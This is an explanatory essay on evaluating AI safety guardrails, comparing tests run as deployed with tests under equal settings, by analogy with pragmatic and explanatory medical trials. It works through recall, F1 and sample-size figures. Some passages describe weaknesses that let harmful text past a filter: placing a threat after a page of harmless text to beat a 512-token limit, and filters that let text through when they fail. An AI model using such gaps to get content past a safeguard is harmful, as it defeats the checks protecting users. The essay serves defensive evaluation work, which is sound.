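# Comparing AI Safety Guardrails: As Deployed or Under Harmonized Conditions

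## What a guardrail comparison fixes and what it leaves free

A guardrail is a component outside a large language model that screens the model's input or output and can block the text, attach a warning or redact part of it. Companies that build products on language models download guardrails, rent them or write their own. To choose between two guardrails, a company can test each one as a customer gets it, with its own limits and settings, or make the settings equal before testing. The two methods can rank the same pair of guardrails in opposite orders.

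A team that runs a chat assistant for long documents might be choosing between two guardrails. One is Granite Guardian HAP 38M, a small open-weight model (anyone can download it) that IBM (2024) released to detect hateful, abusive and profane English text. It has 38 million parameters and runs on an ordinary processor. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026), a study of safeguards for biology assistants, ran it with a limit of 512 tokens, which is a little under 400 English words. Tokens are the word fragments into which language models split text. The other guardrail is the hosted service described in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide. The team sends it text over the internet, free of charge, and gets back a verdict with scores in 13 categories of harm.

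Suppose a user pastes a six-page report with a paragraph of threats on page five. The small model receives roughly the first page and lets the request through. The hosted service flags the report if it accepts the whole thing. This is a good reason to pick the hosted service, but poor evidence that it recognizes threats better, because the small model never received the threats. Whether the miss should count against the small model depends on what the team wants to learn.

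### Where a guardrail sits

*Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes objects such as a model's input and output and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) writes this as a function that returns "allow" or "block" for a piece of content. If it returns "block", a stock refusal replaces the model's answer.

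A guardrail can screen the user's prompt before the main model receives it, or the model's response before the user does. (Some guardrails also inspect the main model's internal state while it runs, which requires access that customers of a hosted model rarely have.) Screening the prompt avoids generating an answer to a bad request, but the guardrail can judge only the request. Screening the response lets the guardrail check the actual answer, but introduces a wait. When an application streams its answer to the user piece by piece, OpenAI delivers the moderation scores only once the full answer exists. Microsoft's cloud platform, which filters both prompts and answers, sends segments to the user as they are ready and stops when it detects content above the configured severity, so the user may already have read the opening.

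### From text to verdict

Most current guardrails contain a guard model, a classifier that labels a text safe or unsafe. The rest of the guardrail cuts the text to length, puts it in the right format, interprets the label and carries out the block.

IBM's small model is a classifier in the narrow sense. A tokenizer splits the text and, in the sample code that IBM publishes, truncates it. The network then produces two numbers, z₀ for "not toxic" and z₁ for "toxic", and the code turns them into a probability:

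p(toxic) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁))

The code picks the label with the larger number, so it flags the text when p is above 0.5. A customer can change this threshold. Lowering it to 0.3 makes the network flag more texts with the same weights.

Other guard models are language models that generate their verdict as text. Mozilla.ai's page *Llama Guard* describes how its library for running many guardrails uses one of these, Meta's Llama Guard 3. The library inserts the prompt, and optionally the response, into a template that lists 14 hazard categories. The model then generates either "safe" or "unsafe", with the codes of any violated categories. The library searches this output for "unsafe" and treats anything else as a pass, so an empty or garbled reply counts as safe. Because this method produces no score, there is no threshold to adjust.

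### The settings that can differ

The first setting to fix or leave free is the input limit, along with the rule for text that exceeds it. Meta's small guard model *Llama Prompt Guard 2* has a 512-token window, and Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning each. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives a default maximum of 10,000 characters for text analysis and also tells customers to split longer text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open-weight guard model, leaves long inputs to a wrapper that truncates them, routes them elsewhere or slides a window along them. The choice of rule can change the verdict. Truncation misses a harmful request if it falls in the part that is cut. Splitting keeps all the text, but it can separate a request from the sentence that makes it harmful. It also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each segment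 of a harmless text has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, a text split into ten segments has a 9.6% chance of at least one flag.

These limits vary even within one study. *RePolicy* (2026), a paper on safeguards for AI agents, ran specialized guard models on recorded agent transcripts under the following token limits.

| Guard model | Context limit | Cap on the input | Form of the verdict |
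|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 32,768 | 2,048 for the user's text, 29,000 for the agent's run | up to 32 tokens |
| ShieldGemma-9B | the model's own | none | numerical score |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 8,192 | none | up to 16 tokens |
| DynaGuard-4B | 32,768 | 30,000 for the whole transcript | up to 16 tokens |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 32,768 | 2,048 for the user's text, 28,000 for the agent's run | up to 128 tokens |

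An agent's run of 9,000 tokens overflows the limit for Llama Guard 4 and fits easily within the one for WildGuard.

A generative guard model receives the text it judges inside a prompt template, while Llama Prompt Guard 2 needs no template. The template can change the verdict because it determines whether the model judges the text as a user's message or as a response. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions is unsafe as a user's message, but a refusal that quotes the request is a safe response. *RePolicy* places the transcript of the agent's run in the response slot for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, but gives it to the 8-billion-parameter version as a single user message.

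Conversation history matters for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues separate guardrails that judge one prompt or response at a time from those that use the whole session. "How much of it would I need?" is harmless by itself but may not be after three messages about poison. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for Llama Guard accepts one prompt and one response, so it leaves out earlier turns unless the customer pastes them in.

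Guardrails also differ in their harm policy, which defines what counts as unsafe and lists the categories. IBM's model screens for hate, abuse and profanity. OpenAI has a category for advice on illicit acts and gives "how to shoplift" as an example, a phrase that contains no offensive language. Llama Prompt Guard 2 covers only attempts to subvert the main model's instructions or safety training, so a plainly worded request for something dangerous is outside its scope. Two guardrails can therefore classify the same text differently even when each applies its own policy correctly. Some policies are adjustable. Dong and colleagues, for example, describe Llama Guard as a model that classifies text into categories the user specifies.

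The threshold turns a score into a flag, and a lower threshold flags more. *HaloGuard 1.0* sets a separate threshold for every label, so that it can favor catching harm in high-risk categories and avoiding false flags in broadly legitimate ones. The choice of labels can also affect how much gets flagged, even without a score. Qwen3Guard has three labels, "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", and someone has to decide whether "controversial" counts as safe or unsafe. Microsoft grades harmful content as low, medium or high severity and lets customers of certain models choose, separately for prompts and answers, whether to filter all three levels, medium and high, or only high.

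Retries and error handling determine what happens when a guardrail returns no usable verdict. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, with an error message attached. OpenAI returns an error in place of the scores, and its sample code for checking a generated answer then halts the program, so nothing gets through. A retry can recover a verdict that would otherwise be lost to a timeout. Testers also have to decide how to handle unusable verdicts. Mahato did not repair malformed output from a moderating model but counted it in the least favorable way, as an intervention when the question was legitimate and as no intervention when it was risky.

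The last settings are hosting and version. A hosted service can time out or reject requests that arrive too fast. Microsoft, for example, allows five text-moderation requests a second on its free tier, which a test script can easily exceed. The model behind the service can also change. OpenAI plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously and warns customers that rules built on its scores may need recalibration, so the same text can get a different verdict later. With open weights, the team can keep the file it tested. Mahato fixed the exact revision of IBM's model before scoring anything.

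### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose a test set has 1,000 texts, 100 of them unsafe, and a guardrail (call it A) produces these verdicts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe texts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe texts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of unsafe texts that the guardrail flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe texts that it flags: 45 of 900, or 5%. Wang and colleagues use this second figure as their measure of what a guardrail costs ordinary users. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe, here 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

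F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 ≈ 0.71

Recall looks only at the top row of the table and the false-positive rate only at the bottom row. Adding more safe texts of the same kind leaves both where they were. Precision mixes the rows, so it moves with the share of unsafe texts in the test. If that share is s, recall is r and the false-positive rate is f, then

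precision = s·r / (s·r + (1 − s)·f)

F1 also depends on the mix of texts. Suppose a more cautious guardrail, B, has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and both guardrails' rates stay fixed while the mix changes.

| Share of unsafe texts | Precision of A | F1 of A | Precision of B | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 0.86 | 98% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 64% | 0.71 | 87% | 0.71 |
| 2% | 25% | 0.38 | 55% | 0.57 |

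Guardrail A has a higher F1 score than guardrail B on a balanced test set. Their scores are level when one text in ten is unsafe, and B's is much higher when one in fifty is, although neither guardrail has changed. An F1 score from a benchmark that is half attacks may therefore mislead a team whose traffic is nearly all harmless.

Recall and the false-positive rate are steadier, but they hold only while the kinds of harmful and harmless text stay the same. If veiled threats replace crude insults, recall will probably fall, whatever the share of harmful text.

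A guardrail's operating point is the recall and false-positive rate it reaches at a given threshold or label rule. A's is 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and B's is 60% and 1%. A and B could even be the same guard model at two thresholds, in which case their F1 scores would differ even though the model's ability to recognize harm is the same.

### Two designs

An as-deployed comparison, like a pragmatic trial in medicine, runs each guardrail with its own settings, limits and interface. The team sends every document whole. IBM's code truncates it and picks the likelier label, while OpenAI's service returns its own flag. If a guardrail times out, the team records whatever its own product would do in that case. The result describes the two complete guardrails on that team's documents.

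In a harmonized comparison, the counterpart of an explanatory trial, the tester makes chosen settings equal to isolate one cause. The team could give both guardrails the same 512 tokens of each document, keep only the kinds of harm that both policies cover, and set each guardrail's threshold so that it flags 1% of the safe documents. It would then compare recall. The result measures how well each guard model recognizes those kinds of harm in text that both received.

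A test can equalize some settings and leave others alone. Mozilla.ai's library puts Llama Guard behind a common interface, and its page *OpenAI Moderation* describes the same setup for OpenAI's hosted classifier. A tester can then call both in the same way, but each keeps its own categories of harm.

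## Explanatory and pragmatic trials in medicine

Medical researchers faced this choice decades before AI guardrails existed. In a randomized trial, investigators assign patients by chance to one treatment or another and compare the groups' outcomes. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large enough difference in outcomes is evidence that the treatments have different effects. But investigators still have to decide what counts as part of "the treatment".

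Schwartz and Lellouch (1967), in *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials*, argued that most trials went wrong at this early stage because investigators mixed up two problems. The first is understanding whether a specific ingredient has an effect, which calls for an explanatory trial, and the second is deciding which treatment to use, which calls for a pragmatic one.

*Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* (Zwarenstein, 2016) traces the idea to Marvin Schneiderman, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, who in 1966 separated "drug-orientated" from "patient-orientated" cancer trials. According to Zvonareva's *The Pragmatic Turn in Clinical Research*, the 1967 paper received only seven citations in its first ten years but had more than 1,200 by 2019.

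### The radiotherapy example

Schwartz and Lellouch imagined a drug that might make tumors more sensitive to radiation. Patients take it for 30 days and then have radiotherapy. The investigators want to compare this with radiotherapy alone, so they have to decide when the patients who get no drug should start radiotherapy.

In the explanatory version, the patients without the drug wait 30 days before radiotherapy, so both groups receive radiation at the same time and differ only in the drug. In the pragmatic version, the patients without the drug start radiotherapy at once, because a doctor who had decided against the drug would have no reason to wait. The groups then differ in both the drug and the delay before radiotherapy.

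Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose radiotherapy controls the tumor in 60% of patients if it starts at once, in 45% after a 30-day wait, and in 55% after 30 days on the drug. The explanatory trial puts the drug group 10 points ahead (55 against 45). The pragmatic trial puts it 5 points behind (55 against 60). Both results are correct. The drug works, but patients do better without it, because the delay costs more than the drug gives back:

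55 − 60 = (55 − 45) + (45 − 60) = 10 − 15

An explanatory trial therefore helps doctors only if it finds no benefit. If the drug group did no better than patients who had waited, doctors could reject the drug, assuming that waiting does not itself help. But if the drug group did better, doctors still would not know whether to prescribe it, because the other group received what Schwartz and Lellouch called "radiotherapy inefficiently administered".

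The pragmatic trial, by contrast, always informs the choice between the two treatments but only sometimes shows what the drug does. If the drug group does better despite the delay, the drug probably has some effect. If the drug group does worse, the drug may have no effect, or one too weak to make up for the delay.

Glasziou and colleagues (2023) point out in *The differences and overlaps between explanatory and pragmatic controlled trials* that a trial with three groups (drug then radiotherapy, delayed radiotherapy, immediate radiotherapy) could answer both the explanatory and the pragmatic question. Such a trial needs more patients, and it raises an ethical problem because some of them would have to wait for cancer treatment without benefiting from the delay.

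The same choice comes up in one of their examples, which compares taking an antibiotic twice a day with taking it four times a day. Two doses are easier to remember, but four keep the level of the drug in the body steadier. If the twice-a-day group takes only its two pills, the trial measures both effects together. Adding two dummy pills a day for that group gives everyone the same schedule to remember, so the trial isolates the effect of steadier drug levels.

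The long-document test of IBM's small model and OpenAI's hosted service has the same structure. The team can create the third group by also sending the hosted service only the 512 tokens that the small model receives. This takes a few extra requests and, unlike in a medical trial, no patient has to wait.

### Treatments, patients and outcomes

In an explanatory trial, the investigators define the treatment strictly and keep everything else equal. In a pragmatic trial, they define it loosely, so that it includes the timing, extra care and adjustments that would normally come with it. Zvonareva points out that Schwartz and Lellouch wanted a pragmatic trial to give each treatment under the conditions that suit it best, even if those conditions are not the usual ones, a detail that later writers often left out. They saw equalized and optimal conditions as complete opposites, but considered the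 difference between a laboratory and an ordinary clinic a matter of degree.

In an as-deployed comparison, a team following the 1967 paper would set up each guardrail the way a competent customer would, which may mean changing the factory defaults. If the instructions for a small model recommend splitting long inputs, the team would split them for that model but send whole documents to a rival that accepts them.

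Placebos raise the same question about what counts as part of the treatment. Zwarenstein gives the example of Franz Mesmer, who said in 1780s Paris that he could cure people with "animal magnetism". Mesmer proposed comparing his patients with similar patients of ordinary doctors, with everyone knowing who was treating them. A royal commission instead ran a blinded test, in which people could not tell whether they were being magnetized, and found no sign that the force existed. Mesmer's patients might still have felt better because they believed in the treatment. A pragmatic trial counts the effect of that belief as part of the treatment, while an explanatory trial uses a placebo to exclude it.

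The purpose of a trial also determines which patients are chosen. In an explanatory trial, investigators look for patients in whom any difference would show up clearly. They may choose severe cases, or exclude people who forgot their pills during a preliminary period. In a pragmatic trial, they take nearly all patients of the kind who will eventually receive the treatment. For guardrails, the equivalent choice is between a test set of clear-cut threats and a random sample of the company's own traffic.

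*Attitudes in clinical trials* (Armitage, 1998) gives tumor shrinkage as a typical explanatory outcome and survival or relief of symptoms as pragmatic ones. A flag on a threatening message is more like tumor shrinkage, whereas the company cares about how many harmful answers reach users and how many harmless requests it turns away.

Armitage doubted that investigators face an either-or choice. Most want to learn about the mechanism and also find out which treatment to use, and the two aims compete within a single trial. Schwartz and Lellouch conceded by the end of their paper that most real problems contain both explanatory and pragmatic elements.

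### Patients who do not take the treatment

In almost every trial, some patients stop taking the drug or never start. An intention-to-treat analysis counts them in the group they were randomly assigned to. A per-protocol analysis counts only the patients who followed the trial protocol.

Suppose investigators assign 1,000 patients to a drug and 1,000 to no drug. In the drug group, 800 people take the drug and 60% of them recover. The other 200 do not take it and 30% of them recover. In total, 540 people in the drug group recover, or 54%. In the group assigned to no drug, 46% recover.

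The drug adds 8 points (54 − 46) in an intention-to-treat analysis. A per-protocol analysis drops the 200 people who skipped the drug and keeps everyone in the other group, since they had no drug to skip. The gain is then 14 points (60 − 46). But the people who took their pills may have been healthier or more careful to begin with. Removing the others from only one group undoes the balance that randomization created.

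Armitage describes a simple model that avoids this bias when estimating the drug's effect on the people who take it. The model assumes that people who skip the drug would recover at the same rate in either group. The no-drug group should then contain about 200 people who would have skipped the drug, 60 of whom recovered. The remaining 400 recoveries came from the other 800 patients, a rate of 50%. So the drug raises the recovery rate of people who take it by 10 percentage points, from 50% to 60%.

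If the drug did nothing, the no-drug group would also recover at 54%. Bias in the per-protocol analysis would still produce an apparent gain of 6 points, while the other two methods would correctly show none. The model depends on its assumption, which Armitage finds reasonable for an outcome like survival but less so for symptoms, since being assigned a drug and giving it up may itself change how a patient feels.

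Schwartz and Lellouch favored keeping withdrawals in a pragmatic trial and excluding them from an explanatory one. Zwarenstein thinks this may be the first mention of intention-to-treat analysis. Intention-to-treat analysis became a regulatory requirement after a dispute over a trial of anturane, a drug tested against second heart attacks. The US Food and Drug Administration had the data reanalyzed with the missing patients included, and the result was no longer statistically significant. Investigators now usually use intention-to-treat as the main analysis in explanatory trials as well. Glasziou and colleagues would like them to avoid the term "per-protocol" because it is confusing.

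A request that gets no verdict is the guardrail equivalent of a skipped pill. Suppose a team sends 1,000 unsafe prompts to a hosted guardrail, which times out on 100 and flags 810 of the other 900. Its recall is 90% per protocol, which counts only those 900. By intention to treat, which counts all 1,000, its recall is 81% if the team's product lets unscreened text through and 91% if the product blocks it. Blocking would also raise the false-positive rate, because harmless requests time out too. If long prompts time out more often, the remaining 900 also differ in difficulty from the 1,000 that a rival guardrail judged.

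One objection Armitage lists is that patients in a trial may skip their pills more or less often than patients in ordinary care, in which case intention-to-treat does not reproduce real life. This applies here too, because a test script that sends requests faster than a free account allows will cause failures that the finished product might never have. Before counting the timeouts against the guardrail, the team should check that they would happen in its product at about the same rate.

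### How many prompts a choice needs

Schwartz and Lellouch also argued that a pragmatic trial needs different statistics. The usual test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that two treatments are equally good. It limits the risk of two errors: declaring a difference where none exists and missing a difference that does exist. Someone who only has to choose between the treatments need not worry about the first error, because if the two are equally good, either choice is fine. The second error cannot occur, because the person always picks one. The only remaining risk is picking the worse treatment, which they called an error of the third kind.

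This risk is tiny in a conventional trial. If investigators test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference they are looking for), they will find a significant result in the wrong direction about once in a million trials. Zwarenstein puts it lower, at one in ten million. A conventional trial therefore provides far more certainty than people need if they only have to choose between treatments.

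Take two guardrails with true recalls of 0.80 and 0.77, and suppose that the team tests each on its own random sample of n unsafe prompts. Write d for the difference between the recalls and V for the sum of their variances per prompt:

d = p₁ − p₂ = 0.03

V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) = 0.16 + 0.1771 = 0.3371

The observed difference will scatter around d with a standard error of √(V/n). If the team simply picks the guardrail with the higher observed recall, it goes wrong when the observed difference falls below zero. To keep the chance of that at γ, it needs

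n = z²(1−γ) × V / d²

where z(1−γ) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share γ above it. For γ = 5%, z is 1.645 and n is about 1,010 prompts per guardrail.

For a two-sided test of the null hypothesis at level α with power 1 − β, the formula is

n = (z(1−α/2) + z(1−β))² × V / d²

With α = 5% and 95% power, the two z values are 1.960 and 1.645, and n is about 4,870 prompts per guardrail. Choosing between the guardrails takes roughly a fifth as many prompts as testing whether they differ.

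If the true gap in recall between two guardrails is three points, a conventional test with 1,010 prompts per guardrail would find a significant difference only about 38% of the time. A team that required significance would usually report finding no difference, even though the guardrail with the higher observed recall is 95% likely to be the better one.

If the true gap is smaller, the team will pick the worse guardrail more often but lose less recall each time. With recalls of 0.80 and 0.79, it would choose wrongly about 29% of the time and lose one percentage point of recall when it did. For recalls near these values, the average loss stays below about a third of a percentage point, whatever the gap.

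All this holds only if switching costs nothing. A team that has neither guardrail, and would find both equally cheap and easy to install, roughly meets that condition. A team that already runs one of them does not. Suppose that moving to the other would take enough work that the team would want at least two extra points of recall in return. It should then switch only if the observed advantage is more than two points. Write c for this cost in recall, here 0.02. To have a 95% chance of switching when the true advantage is three points, the team needs

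n = z²(0.95) × V / (d − c)²

which comes to about 9,120 prompts per guardrail, nine times as many as before and nearly twice as many as the conventional test. The guardrails also have to be similar in other respects. If the one with the higher recall flags many more harmless requests, choosing on recall alone could be a mistake however many prompts the team uses.

Armitage was skeptical of this part of the 1967 paper because doctors rarely change a therapy straight after a trial, especially on the sign of a nonsignificant difference. They also want to know how large the difference probably is and how sure they can be of it. This is a fair description of medicine, where one trial informs thousands of doctors with different patients and costs. A single company choosing its first guardrail is much closer to the situation Schwartz and Lellouch had in mind. The conventional test is more suitable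 for a published claim that one guardrail is better than another, because readers will take the claim as fact and some will have switching costs.

### Whether the two kinds of trial find different effects

The evidence that explanatory trials find larger effects is weaker than one might expect, given that investigators choose the patients and conditions in which the treatment is most likely to work.

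Sajobi, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of meta-analytic methods for synthesizing evidence*, looked at 31 trial results on preventing obesity in children aged 6 to 12. Three raters scored each trial's design on nine features, from 1 (completely explanatory) to 5 (completely pragmatic), and the researchers called a trial explanatory if its average score was below 3. The pooled effect was a reduction in body mass index of 0.32 standard deviations in the explanatory trials and 0.12 in the pragmatic ones.

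The estimated effect is more than twice as large in the explanatory group, but only five of the 31 results counted as explanatory, and four of those came from a single study. The 95% confidence interval for the explanatory group (−0.88 to 0.33) includes zero (no effect) and the entire interval for the pragmatic group (−0.19 to −0.06).

The comparison also depends on where the line between explanatory and pragmatic trials is drawn. Eight of the results counted as pragmatic had an average score of exactly 3.0. If those eight were counted as explanatory, the simple average of the effects that Sajobi and colleagues list would be −0.15 for explanatory trials and −0.19 for pragmatic ones, which reverses the order. They also cite an earlier analysis of obesity trials, by Yoong and colleagues, once as having found no difference between the two kinds and once as support for larger effects in explanatory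 trials. These data do not establish whether effects differ between the two kinds of trial.

Zwarenstein compares two trials from 1986 that gave heart-attack patients the same dose of streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug. The more explanatory trial, ISAM, used a placebo, took place in specialist hospitals, excluded patients over 75, and required treatment within six hours of the first symptoms. It enrolled 1,700 patients and found no significant difference in deaths within 21 days. The more pragmatic trial, GISSI, took place in over 90% of Italy's coronary care units, had only two exclusion criteria, and accepted patients up to 12 hours after symptoms began. It enrolled 11,806 patients and found that 10.7% of those given the drug died within 21 days, compared with 13% of those not given it.

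Here only the pragmatic trial found the benefit, probably mainly because it was larger. If the drug had the same effect in ISAM as in GISSI, a trial of 1,700 patients split evenly would have had only about a 31% chance of a significant result. GISSI could be so large because its simple entry rules and light data collection kept the cost per patient low. The streptokinase trials are therefore good evidence that a simple design can increase statistical power, but they provide little evidence about whether the drug worked better under one set of conditions than the other.

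In medicine, the explanatory and pragmatic trials of a treatment usually involve different patients, hospitals and years, so it is hard to tell which difference in design caused a difference in results. Guardrail researchers can avoid this problem by running the same two guardrails on the same prompts, both as deployed and under harmonized conditions, and measuring how much the result changes.

### The case against pragmatism

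By 2009, pragmatic trials had become popular, and some supporters argued that only such trials could inform real decisions. In *Against pragmatism*, Kent and Kitsios (2009) objected to the idea that a pragmatic trial measures the true effect of a treatment. They compared a treatment's effect to the weight of a liter of water, which is about a kilogram on Earth and a little over a third of that on Mars, though neither is the true weight. A treatment likewise has different effects in different patients and hospitals, and a pragmatic trial measures one of those effects.

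They also worried that a pragmatic trial that finds no benefit is hard to interpret, because the treatment may not work, patients may have skipped it, or staff may have lacked experience. An explanatory trial that finds no benefit under ideal conditions is much stronger evidence that the treatment does not work. If an earlier explanatory trial found a benefit and a later pragmatic one did not, they would conclude that the treatment works in some situations and not others.

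A pragmatic trial with a positive result can also mislead, because it reports an average over very different people. Kent and Kitsios describe an 85-year-old woman with recent diabetes and heart failure who already takes five drugs. They would not give her a new diabetes pill even if she met the entry criteria of a successful pragmatic trial, because she would gain too little to justify the risk of another drug.

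They also feared that testing demanding treatments in poorly equipped clinics would make "usual care" the standard to aim for. A treatment that needs better organization would fail the test, and the clinics would have an excuse not to improve.

Some of this also applies to guardrail testing. If a guardrail does badly as deployed, the guard model may be poor or it may be badly configured, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. An average over all of a company's traffic can hide the fact that a guardrail works well in English but badly in Thai. A company that tests only with default settings may reject a guardrail that would have been the best of the group after an afternoon of adjustment.

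Later work on pragmatic trials meets part of the criticism. Zwarenstein, a prominent advocate of these trials, accepts that there are many real worlds and that readers have to judge how closely a trial resembles their own. Norton, Loudon and colleagues (2021), in *Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent*, state that a pragmatic trial has to represent the settings in which people will use its results, but need not apply to all ordinary care. This is a more modest aim than the one Kent and Kitsios criticized, so their point about the weight of water applies equally to both designs.

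The worry about usual care also applies less to the original paper. Zvonareva shows that later authors, including the creators of PRECIS, a tool for scoring trial designs, changed the pragmatic question from "Which treatment should we prefer?" to "Does this treatment work under usual conditions?" Schwartz and Lellouch wanted each treatment to have conditions that suited it. The objection about averages still holds, because a larger or more representative trial does not help the 85-year-old woman unless the investigators also report results separately for patients like her.

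*When Pills Get a Pass and Lifestyle Treatments Don't* (2026) objects to requiring evidence from routine care for some treatments while accepting others on the basis of controlled trials. A buyer makes the same mistake by comparing one guardrail's score on a clean benchmark with another's record in a live product, where it also has to handle timeouts, odd formatting and truncated text.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

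Even within medicine, the distinction between explanatory and pragmatic trials does not transfer automatically. Norton and colleagues had to rework all nine parts of the PRECIS tool to apply it to trials of ways to change what doctors do, such as feedback or training. Guardrails differ even more than these do from the drugs discussed in the 1967 paper.

The most useful difference is that a team can send the same prompt to every guardrail and compare the results directly. A cancer patient cannot have both immediate and delayed radiotherapy, so investigators need two groups, and they randomize patients to make the groups comparable. Teams comparing guardrails often don't need to randomize, and they need fewer prompts than if each guardrail received a separate set.

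The guardrails with recalls of 0.80 and 0.77 might disagree on 9% of unsafe prompts, with 6% flagged only by the better one and 3% only by the worse one. The 91% on which they agree do not help tell them apart. The variance per prompt is then the rate of disagreement minus the squared difference in recall, 0.09 − 0.03² = 0.0891, instead of 0.3371. The team can keep its risk of picking the worse guardrail at 5% with about 270 prompts, each judged by both guardrails, instead of 1,010 for each. The conventional test needs about 1,290 shared prompts instead of 4,870 per guardrail. The reduction is smaller if the guardrails disagree more often.

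Randomization is still useful in a live product because guardrails affect what users do next. Someone whose request is blocked may rephrase it, give up or move to another service. Replaying old prompts cannot show how users would react to a different guardrail, because the users who wrote them were reacting to the guardrail running at the time. To measure those reactions, a company would have to assign users to guardrails at random, much as in a medical trial.

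Guardrails also resemble diagnostic tests at least as much as treatments. Doctors call recall sensitivity, and the false-positive rate is one minus specificity. A treatment trial can count deaths, which are rarely in dispute. Researchers evaluating a diagnostic test need a separate way to know who has the disease, and guardrail testers similarly depend on people or models to label texts as safe or unsafe. If a label is wrong, a guardrail that classifies the text correctly can be scored as making an error.

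The comparison with diagnostic tests also shows that a correct verdict does not guarantee a benefit. A better scan helps patients only if doctors can treat what it finds. Similarly, flagging a dangerous request prevents harm only if the product then blocks the answer, the main model would otherwise have given a harmful one, and the user cannot easily get it elsewhere.

Finally, unlike most diseases, attackers adapt. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, but publishing a trial does not change how a tumor behaves. People who want to get around a guardrail can read about its weaknesses or find them by trial and error. In the team's current traffic, perhaps one threat in twenty comes after the first 512 tokens, so truncation lowers the small model's recall by at most five points. Once attackers learn about the limit, they can put a page of harmless text before every threat, and the model's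 recall on those attacks would fall to about zero.

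## The case for comparing guardrails as deployed

Users and attackers deal with a guardrail as the company installed it. If the guardrail cuts off the last pages of a document and a threat gets through, the victim is harmed even if the guard model would have recognized it. The case for as-deployed comparisons is that a test should count such a failure in full. A short input limit is as much a weakness of the product as a poor classifier, and attackers may find it easier to exploit.

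Equal settings can also hide the strengths of the better product. If a tester cuts every report to the 512 tokens that a small model accepts, the test doesn't measure a rival's ability to handle the whole report. The tester could instead split each report for the small model, but then the result depends partly on the tester's own splitting code. Similarly, Llama Guard 3, as Mozilla.ai's library runs it, gives a label without a score, so a tester who wants one decision rule for every guardrail has to ignore the scores that the others provide. After a few such adjustments, the guardrails may be running in configurations that no customer would use.

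### Better parts and better products

A product can catch fewer threats after its guard model is replaced with one that scores better. Suppose a company's guard model flags 80% of the threats it receives, and the company replaces it with one that flags 90%. The new model is slower and times out on 15% of requests, which the product lets through. The product now catches 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of threats, 3.5 percentage points less than before. For reasons like this, Mahato wants testers to evaluate the whole access path, from the user's request to the delivered answer.

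Much of the research on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) has tested only part of a deployed system. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, by Xin, Chen and colleagues, criticizes earlier evaluations for attacking the main model without the filters that normally surround it.

*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that the many conference papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, do not collectively address the right problems. It calls for researchers to put clear product safety specifications ahead of abstract social biases or ethical principles, and to model what real attackers might do. It also calls for tests of whole systems, because deployment creates both new threats and new defenses. One of those defenses is to detect malicious users and ban them.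 A benchmark that scores each prompt separately gives a product no credit for bans, even if they stop most attackers after a few attempts.

This argument is about priorities and is not evidence of how much system-level results differ from model-level ones. In *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of rented AI models, only 15 of the 50 studies of defenses (30%) included a production service, compared with 45 of the 70 studies of attacks and measurements (64%). Access probably explains part of the gap, since anyone with an account can attack a hosted service but only the provider can install a new defense inside it. Still, most of the defense studies provide no direct evidence about a service that customers can buy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cautions that not all technical safeguards have been "equally proven in the real world", although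 developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input and output filters.

### Ten guardrails and 68 real failures

Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, asked how many publicly reported chatbot failures a guardrail would have prevented. They reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 conversations. They made a safe version of each by rewriting only the chatbot's replies. In one original conversation, Meta's BlenderBot calls a Dutch politician a terrorist. In the safe version, it explains what the word means and describes her career.

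They ran ten moderation systems on both sets. None could assess a whole conversation. Six took single messages and four took the latest exchange, so the researchers adapted the procedure to each system. In the unsafe set, they checked messages from both sides and counted a conversation as flagged if the guardrail flagged any message. Where a separate detector for prompt injection (text that tries to override the chatbot's instructions) was available, they ran it on the user's messages first.

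| Guardrail | Unsafe conversations flagged (of 68) | Recall | Safe conversations flagged (of 68) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 | 76% | 35 | 51% |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 | 69% | 8 | 12% |
| Lakera | 38 | 56% | 33 | 49% |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 50% | 17 | 25% |
| Azure AI Content Safety, with Prompt Shield | 33 | 49% | 1 | 1% |
| Llama Guard, with Prompt Guard | 29 | 43% | 12 | 18% |
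| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 43% | 19 | 28% |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 35% | 12 | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 12% | 0 | 0% |
| Perspective | 7 | 10% | 0 | 0% |

(The false-positive rates here use all 68 safe conversations as the denominator. The column with that name in the paper divides false alarms by the total number of flags, which gives one minus precision.)

For a company choosing a guardrail, some of these results are more useful than a score for harm recognition. Granite Guardian caught one more failure than Microsoft's Azure service but flagged 16 more safe conversations. OpenAI's classifier raised no false alarms but missed 60 of the 68 failures. Many of those misses probably reflect its policy, which covers things like hate, violence and illicit advice. False information was the most common problem in the incidents, at more than a third of the total. A harmonized comparison would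 drop the false statements as outside the shared policy, but a company would worry about them if its chatbot might promise customers a discount that does not exist, as Air Canada's did.

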